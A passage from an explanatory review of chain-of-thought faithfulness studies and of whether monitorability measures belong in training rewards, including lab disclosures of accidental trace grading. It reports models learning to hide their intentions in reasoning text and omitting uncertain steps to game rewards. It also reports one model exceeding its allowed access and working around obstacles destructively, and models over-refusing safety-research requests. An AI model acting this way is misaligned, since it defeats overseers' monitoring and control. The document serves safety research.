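Because each run receives a randomly chosen plan, nothing else about the run can explain a difference in outcomes between the plans. This is an advantage over most mediation studies, in which researchers can randomize the treatment but not the mediator and have to assume they have measured every common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

The developer still has to decide where the mediator begins. Suppose the new instruction also makes the model restate the question before planning, and a good restatement improves both the plan and its execution. Nguyen and colleagues call such a variable an intermediate confounder, and it makes direct and indirect effects impossible to separate with ordinary data. In an experiment, the developer can insert the plan alone or the restatement together with the plan. These are different mediators, and the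 results may differ.

Random insertion measures the effect of a plan's whole text. Correct plans may be longer or clearer than wrong ones, so a difference in their effects is not necessarily due to correctness. Comparing two plans that differ only in the error is a better test. In the manatee problem, for example, the developer could insert step 4 once with the salivary glands as its input and once with the number of manatees. A single pair shows only the effect of that error, so a general claim about wrong inputs needs many such pairs.

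A model may also treat inserted text differently from its own. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), a study of trace length, avoids this problem by comparing traces that the model wrote itself. It samples the same model repeatedly on each question and picks a short and a long trace that follow the same plan. Because this choice is not random, the traces could still differ in something besides length. The counterfactual importance of sentences, described earlier, also relies on alternatives that the model produces itself.

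Activations are harder to set experimentally than text, and both the failed and the successful edits described earlier may have changed more than one mediator.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Researchers often discard failed runs before they study the reasoning, for instance to examine "successful" traces. In the plan example, this would hide both effects. Among right answers, 54 of every 58 follow a correct plan under the old instruction (93.1%) and 56 of every 58 under the new one (96.6%), so the 20-point improvement in plans shrinks to 3.5 points. The damage to execution can't be seen at all, because every remaining run succeeded.

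Discarding failed runs can also create a correlation. A run with a bad plan usually needs some other advantage to succeed, such as an easy problem, so among right answers, bad plans tend to occur with easy problems. Keeping all runs avoids this. If an experiment needs problems that the model can solve, researchers can choose them using one set of runs and take measurements from another.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether an error in one step of a trace would change the model's answer from right to wrong. They inserted the error, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Because the test required answers that were right to begin with, they kept only the 7,691 of 11,390 questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. The model's accuracy was 86.5% on GSM8K but 57.9% on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, so they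 had to discard a much larger share of the harder questions.

The inserted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that a model relies more on its written steps when a task is hard for it. Selecting traces with right answers makes the size of this difference uncertain, because right answers to hard questions are more often lucky, and almost any change to the trace might make a lucky answer wrong. Researchers could measure how often this happens by inserting a harmless change at the same point.

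Their best evidence comes from narrower comparisons. Within MMLU, where all questions have four options and the researchers inserted the same kinds of error, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called global facts. To separate the difficulty of the task from the kind of error, they also compared two kinds of error on two tasks:

| Inserted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
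|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

In a regression on all their data, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. This split can mislead because the kind of error had opposite effects on different tasks, which partly cancel in an average, as the effects of the new instruction did. The table shows that the kind of error made a difference of 46 points on multistep arithmetic, because a wrong number damages a calculation directly. On two other tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, wrong numbers did slightly less harm than misleading statements.

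### When the mediator is mislabeled

Mistakes in labeling plans as correct or wrong change the estimates. Suppose a judge in the plan example mislabels 10% of the correct plans and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of plans labeled "correct" would then rise from 58% to 74% instead of from 60% to 80%. The success rates of the two labeled groups would also be closer together, because each group would contain some plans that belong in the other. With data from ordinary runs, the developer would estimate the benefit of the better plans at 10 points instead of 16 under the old execution, and at 6 instead of 12 under the new one.

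*Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, a methods study from epidemiology, found the same tendency in simulations. With standard methods, random error in a continuous mediator led to an underestimate of the mediated effect. The missing part then appears as a direct effect. Non-random errors can have other consequences. A judge that called a plan correct whenever the final answer was right would label 58% of the plans correct under both instructions, and the developer would conclude that the new instruction had not changed the plans or their execution. This is a realistic danger because Yeadon and colleagues found that language models looking for faulty steps largely checked the final answer.

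The remedy is to have people label a random sample without seeing the final answers, and to use their labels to estimate the judge's error rates. A simple correction then recovers the true share of correct plans:

true share = (labeled share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

In the example, (0.58 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.6 and (0.74 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.8. The sample should include runs under both instructions, because the judge may make more mistakes on one kind of plan than the other.

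Jia and Mu had two people label 500 of their continuations. The annotators agreed in every case on whether the inserted error had led to a wrong answer, and their judgment matched the study's label 96.2% of the time. The match fell to 76.0% when the labels also had to show whether the model had openly corrected the error or silently ignored it. In a random part of the sample, people found that the error had led to a wrong answer in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% according to the study's labels, mainly because the labeling program had misjudged answers given as words or letters. The corrected figure was still higher than on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%), so the ranking of the datasets stayed the same, but the gaps between them narrowed.

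### The reasoning chain as a mediator

In 2024, Paul, West and colleagues, in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to the whole reasoning chain. The question was the treatment, the chain the mediator and the answer the outcome. GPT-4 rewrote each question so that the answer might change, for example from "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to the same question about Neptune, and the researchers removed poor rewrites by hand. They then combined questions and chains:

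indirect effect = accuracy with the original question and chain − accuracy with the original question and the other question's chain

direct effect = accuracy with the original question and chain − accuracy with the other question and the original chain

The twelve models differed widely. On GSM8K, the indirect effect was 56 points for ChatGPT and 21 for GPT-4, while the direct effect was 1 point for ChatGPT and 30 for GPT-4. GPT-4 often recognized that the steps, which came from another question, were wrong and worked out the answer again. Paul and colleagues treat a low indirect effect as a sign that a model does not use its reasoning reliably, but a careful solver would also reject such a chain. A large indirect effect shows that the chain can change the answer, but a small one can mean either that the model ignores its chains or that it checks them.

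The indirect effect also depended on which model wrote the chain. When Paul and colleagues tested ChatGPT on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the effect was 15.3 points with ChatGPT's own chains and 2.6 with GPT-4's. (They call the second figure a "controlled" effect, but Nguyen and colleagues use that term for the direct effect when everyone has the same value of the mediator.) They tested most of the twelve models only with GPT-4's chains, so those results may be weak evidence of how the models use their own.

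Paul and colleagues found that the indirect effect for Llama-3-70B on GSM8K fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step problems. This seems to contradict Jia and Mu's finding that errors do more damage on harder tasks, but the two studies used different measures. Accuracy cannot fall by more than its starting value, which is usually lower on long problems, whereas Jia and Mu started only from right answers. Paul and colleagues also replaced the whole chain rather than one step.

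Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a hint as the treatment, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the probability of the hinted answer as the outcome. They examined chains that did not mention the hint. They measured the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the original chain, and the indirect effect by removing the hint but using the chain the model had written with it.

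With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets. A hint can therefore work through a chain that never mentions it, for instance by leading the model to argue against the other options. When the hint was an answer in a block of metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. In Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the chain made the hinted answer less likely. This resembles the cancelling effects in the plan example, because looking only at the final answer would understate the hint's influence outside the chain.

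Both studies measure the direct and indirect effects from the same starting point, the original question with its original chain, so the two effects may not add up to the total. In the plan example, this method would give −12 for execution and +16 for plans, a sum of +4, although the total effect is zero. Such figures don't support statements like "60% of the effect goes through the chain" without the fourth combination.

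Zaman and Srivastava also relied on a judge to select chains. The judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, which was possible because few chains mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. Some of the chains it marked as not mentioning the hint must therefore have mentioned it. This weakens the conclusion about chains that don't mention the hint, but not the finding that chains carry part of the effect.

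### Sorting models by causal structure

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, turned two interventions into a classification. They replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning, and separately added a misleading remark to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. For each model and task, a statistical test showed whether accuracy fell significantly. This gives four types:

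| | Remark has no significant effect | Remark lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Random reasoning lowers accuracy** | Causal chain (ideal) | Full connection |
| **Random reasoning has no significant effect** | Isolation | Common cause |

In the ideal type, the answer depends on the reasoning but not on the remark. Five ordinary language models were ideal in 9 of 30 combinations of model and task (30%), and five reasoning models were ideal in 19 of 30 (63%). Most of the difference came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were ideal in 10 of 12 cases. The other three reasoning models, which were trained to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1, were ideal in half of their cases, the same share as the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

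The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with outcome rewards, and the number of ideal cases rose from one to four out of six. They conclude that this kind of training strengthens the causal role of reasoning. But the average effect of random reasoning hardly changed, going from 61% of the largest possible drop before training to 59% afterwards. The main change was in the effect of the remark, and it was sometimes small. On the logic test LogiQA, that effect fell from 3.1% to 1.9%, which was enough to move the model from "full connection" to "ideal".

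Such jumps are a weakness of any classification based on statistical significance. The study recorded no effect when random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 4.9 points on a logic test with 204 problems, but it did record one when the misleading remark lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by only 1.8 points on 500 addition problems. A missing arrow can therefore mean that the test was too small to detect an effect. Reporting the size of each effect with its uncertainty would avoid the problem.

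The interventions show less about how a model reasons than the names of the types suggest. If random reasoning does no harm, the model may have memorized the answer, as Fu and colleagues say of the isolation type, but it may also have solved the problem again. If random reasoning does harm, the model may have been following the argument or only copying a result from it, and copying was the main effect in Garcia's test with stated answers. The misleading remark tests only one kind of outside influence.

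The results for DeepSeek-R1 need similar care. This model writes a long thinking section and then a shorter solution. On multiplication problems, replacing the thinking with random text lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing the solution lowered it by 34. The small drop does not show that the thinking was useless, because the researchers kept the original solution, which already contained whatever the thinking had contributed. They measured only the thinking's direct effect, not its indirect effect through the solution.

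All these experiments test whether the written text influences the answer. They do not show whether the text describes the computation inside the model, a limit that Paul and colleagues state for their own method. Wang gives three requirements for stronger evidence: changing a relevant step should systematically change the answer, adding the same amount of computation without that content should not have the same effect, and the answer should not be fixed inside the model before the trace reaches it. Replacing and editing chains mainly tests the first requirement. That can be enough for a developer who wants to improve a prompt. If inserting better plans raises accuracy from 58% to 74%, better plans are useful whatever the model does internally.

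## Whether a measurement should enter the training reward

A developer who can measure faulty steps can also train a model to avoid them, but this may spoil the measurement. Whether the training is worthwhile depends partly on what the reasoning text is for. A student reading a derivation needs it to be correct, while an engineer diagnosing a model's errors needs them to appear in the trace.

### The case for rewarding good steps

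OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced Lightman and colleagues' results, argues for process supervision for reasons of both safety and accuracy. In OpenAI's view, an outcome reward can reinforce a bad process, whereas rewarding each correct step trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. OpenAI expected such reasoning to be easier to interpret because the model would follow a process people had approved. Safety methods sometimes make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI argued that the tax was negative in mathematics because process supervision also led to more right answers.

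OpenAI's study left its generator unchanged, so it supports the claim about right answers better than the claim about reasoning. OpenAI also said it did not know how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues found that process-based methods lowered trace error, but that training on the choices of an outcome-supervised reward model did too.

Korbak and colleagues write that process supervision could make models reason more safely and help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. Their main concern is monitorability, the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. They still think developers could justify a small loss of monitorability if process supervision dramatically improved a model's alignment.

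### The case for leaving reasoning text alone

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target. Reasoning text is especially vulnerable because the model itself writes the text that earns the reward. For example, when Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, their model began leaving out steps it was unsure of.

Penalizing false steps in training can make a model's errors harder to diagnose, even when its mathematics improves. Suppose a model working on the manatee problem often adds the wrong quantity, notices, and corrects the sum on the next line. If training penalizes every false step, the model may learn to write only the correct line. The student gets a cleaner derivation, but the engineer can no longer see that the model tends to confuse manatees with salivary glands.

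OpenAI researchers found that when training puts enough pressure on a model's reasoning text, the model can learn to write reasoning that no longer reveals what it intends. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz uses this finding to argue for a strict rule that developers should train on the output and never on the technique that shows when a model is misbehaving.

OpenAI has tried to follow such a rule with its reasoning models, though it recommended nearly the opposite in 2023. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), the company reasoned that much of a reasoning model's capability comes from its written reasoning, and that a model rewarded only for results has no direct incentive to keep unwanted aims out of that text. OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the traces, and secondarily to stop others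 from training their own models on them. Korbak and colleagues likewise write that a company that shows traces to the public may feel obliged to make them look safe.

The rule removes only the direct incentive. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the company can rely less and less on monitoring traces. Models now mix reasoning with tool calls and messages to people and other models, and OpenAI has to supervise many of these. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Leaving traces unrewarded may therefore slow the loss of monitorability without stopping it.

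Anthropic also tries not to train on reasoning text, although it trusts that text less. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. The company claims only that the model probably isn't reasoning at length about information the text leaves out, because long chains of reasoning have to pass through the text. One piece of evidence is that replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so the model was apparently not relying on hidden meanings in the wording. Anthropic's argument for keeping reasoning text out of training is that supervising it could distort evaluation results, even if the training problems are quite different from the evaluation problems.

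### What laboratories have disclosed

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports its evaluations of the model, to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic disclosed two exceptions in its risk report on Mythos Preview. It had selected some fine-tuning data, based on earlier models' transcripts, using filters that could read the chain of thought. A technical error had also let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, all in computer use, office work or a small set of science and engineering tasks.

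There had been earlier lapses, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI later found a similar error in its own training, which Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines. (CoT stands for chain of thought and RL for reinforcement learning.)

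| Model | How traces reached the training signal | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Apparently unclear priorities about avoiding it | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Another technical error, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Model graders could read the traces | 1.5% of attempts |

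OpenAI discovered its error with a program that scans training runs for graders with access to traces. It then checked for damage and found that graders gave about the same scores whether or not they could read the traces, and that a monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and again found no effect on the monitorability score.

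Redwood Research, a safety organization, judged that these tests removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for the tests to detect. Two graders that cannot see the traces might disagree on 3% of attempts because their prompts differ slightly, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing the traces. In one of Redwood's hypothetical cases, a worrying kind of remark appears in 0.1% of the graded traces, and the grader marks down only those. With traces graded in 1.5% of attempts, that would affect 15 in every million attempts. Over a very long training run, this kind of remark might disappear while the average monitorability score stayed the same.

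OpenAI also deliberately trained models with pressure on their traces. In nearly every case, more samples were affected than in any released model, and various properties of the traces did not change. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but other properties might change after less training.

### How a measure becomes a target indirectly

A measure can influence training without appearing in any reward formula, commonly when developers use it to filter training data. Suppose 10 of 100 traces contain a flaw and a judge detects 6 of them. If the developer removes those 6 and fine-tunes a model on the other 94, the model learns from 4 flawed traces, all of a kind the judge misses. The judge now flags nothing in the training data, and it may flag little in the new model's traces for the same reason.

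Filtering can also affect later models, because a company can stop rewarding reasoning text and still pass on habits that such rewards produced. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic traces this line back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

Using a measurement to choose among checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training, is a weaker form of selection than putting it in the reward. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines. This is sensible, but the chosen checkpoint's score will tend to be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too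 high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new problems removes this error, but it does not help if the measure is misleading, for instance because it favours checkpoints that write tidier text.

Revising a prompt until a score improves doesn't change the model's weights, but the score then measures how well the prompt suits the test. If the developer then trains the model on data generated with that prompt, the choice of prompt affects the weights too. Anthropic warns that repeatedly adjusting training based on an evaluation's results can have much the same effect as training on the evaluation, especially when developers can adjust many things.

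Even repairing faulty tasks can put selection pressure on traces. If developers read traces to find tasks that reward cheating, fix those tasks and retrain, then over several runs they select for models whose traces give no cause for concern. Leaving a known fault in place would be worse, so how developers fix it matters. When Claude models refused too many requests about AI safety research, Anthropic found that an imbalance in existing training data made certain styles of prompt trigger refusals. It corrected the imbalance without training on any safety-research requests, so those requests remained a fair test.

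Rewards for the output can also affect the trace, because the same weights produce both. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this spillover, or training on earlier models' outputs, matters more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. In the article on Anthropic's errors, one of its researchers guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do mainly because they don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the output. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could eventually replace some of the guesswork.

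### Rewarding something other than the steps of a trace

A developer can reward the visible solution and leave the reasoning trace before it unscored. The student then gets a checked derivation, and the engineer keeps a record that the reward doesn't directly shape. Shao and colleagues' grading of finished proofs could be used this way with a model that reasons privately first. This requires a clear boundary between trace and solution, and even then, rewarding the solution can make the trace resemble the polished text.

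For agents, rewarding checked actions is often better, because a program can verify a refund or a file change regardless of what the agent writes about it. During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes took more access than a task allowed or worked around obstacles destructively. Anthropic added training tasks that penalize such actions. These tasks give no reward for completing the work, so the model gains nothing by doing the same thing less visibly. But when only actions are rewarded, a good action taken for a bad reason still earns full reward.

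Rewarding the form of a trace, such as its length, can make the trace less complete or harder to understand, even though the reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. Anwar and Bakker trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces by penalizing length. A language model rated how complete and understandable the traces were on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The model had saved tokens partly by leaving out reasoning that a reader would need.

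Anwar and Bakker then tried to restore the missing information with another reward on the trace. For each question, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output, and every output earns its trace a reward:

reward = [ln p(output | question, its own trace) − ln(average p(output | question, trace) over all the traces)] ÷ length of the output

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three other traces. The average across all four is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four traces, the reward is zero. Training concentrates on the least informative traces. A separate penalty discourages changes in which outputs follow a given trace, which makes it harder for the model to raise its reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

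This recovered 56% of the lost rating on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but it recovered only 24% on AIME problems. The reward doesn't include any monitor's output, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor flags. However, Anwar and Bakker concede that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't get better at manipulating its traces.

Their reward depends on whether a trace helps predict the output, not on whether its steps are sound. In the manatee problem, the valid trace and the wrong-input trace both make 14 very likely, so the reward would barely distinguish them. The reward might preserve the information an engineer needs to find the wrong input, but correcting the fault would require another method.

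### Probes that stay out of training

Activation-based measures have a practical advantage over text, because users and human raters never see activations and are less likely to put accidental pressure on them. Otherwise, as Korbak and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning on outcomes treats unsupervised reasoning text largely as it treats activations, shaping both only through their contribution to the answer. A developer loses this protection from direct pressure by rewarding either the reasoning text or a low error score from a probe. Anthropic's policy accordingly covers monitors that read activations as well as those that read text.

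A probe kept out of training can still become inaccurate, because any further training changes the model's weights. A direction in activation space that once indicated an error may later indicate something else.

A probe is most useful as a second measure whose weaknesses differ from those of the text. If a step checker's score improves after training but a refitted probe that was kept out of the reward finds as many errors as before, the developer has reason to have people read some traces. Pachocki also sees great value in combining the two kinds of monitoring. They are not fully independent, however, since Anwar and Bakker found that training a model to write more informative traces also helped probes predict unsafe behaviour.

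### Keeping measurement and training apart

Anthropic separates its oversight from its remedies in the way that machine-learning researchers separate test data from training data. Its audits and monitors play the part of the test set, and it does not develop remedies against them. When they reveal a problem, the company builds a small, fixed evaluation that recreates it and tries out remedies on that. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source. A developer who finds wrong-input errors could adapt this as follows:

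1. Seal a set of diagnostic problems before training. Build a second set for trying out remedies, and take the training problems from elsewhere. If the sealed problems count animals, the training problems might concern recipes or train timetables, because random splitting would leave near-copies on both sides.
2. Keep a register of every measure and of everything that uses it, including rewards, data filters, checkpoint choices and prompt revisions. A measure that influenced any of these is no longer independent evidence about the resulting model.
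3. Test whether the register is true. Inspect a random sample of the exact inputs to the reward code, and separately alter only the trace in some attempts to see whether the reward changes.
4. After each training run, test the measure again as well as the model.

Redwood Research recommends both checks in step 3 and estimates that auditing 100 random inputs would probably have revealed the 8% error. The chance of missing it would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. An error that affects 0.01% of inputs would appear in such a sample only 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 30,000 inputs. Altering traces is easier to automate on that scale. The alterations need to vary, because changing a number, for example, won't reveal a reward for writing in one language. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks.

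Retesting a checker after training requires human labels, because the share of traces it flags can fall even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose a checker flags 90% of faulty traces and 10% of sound ones, and 30% of the model's traces are faulty. It flags 34% of all traces before training and 20% afterwards. If the checker works as well as before, the share of faulty traces has fallen to 12.5%. But the checker would also flag 20% if 30% of traces were still faulty and it now caught only 43% of them, while still flagging 10% of sound ones. People who label 200 randomly chosen traces would find about 25 faulty ones in the first case and about 60 in the second.

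This applies even if the measure was never used in training, because a new model may write differently. OpenAI has added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of o3 and several GPT-5 models, and has released datasets and code so that other developers can run many of the same tests. Comparing results across models can reveal a decline that a single result would not show. In September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted the company's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. A trace checker that worked well on those models would need new human labels before anyone could trust its results on Astra.
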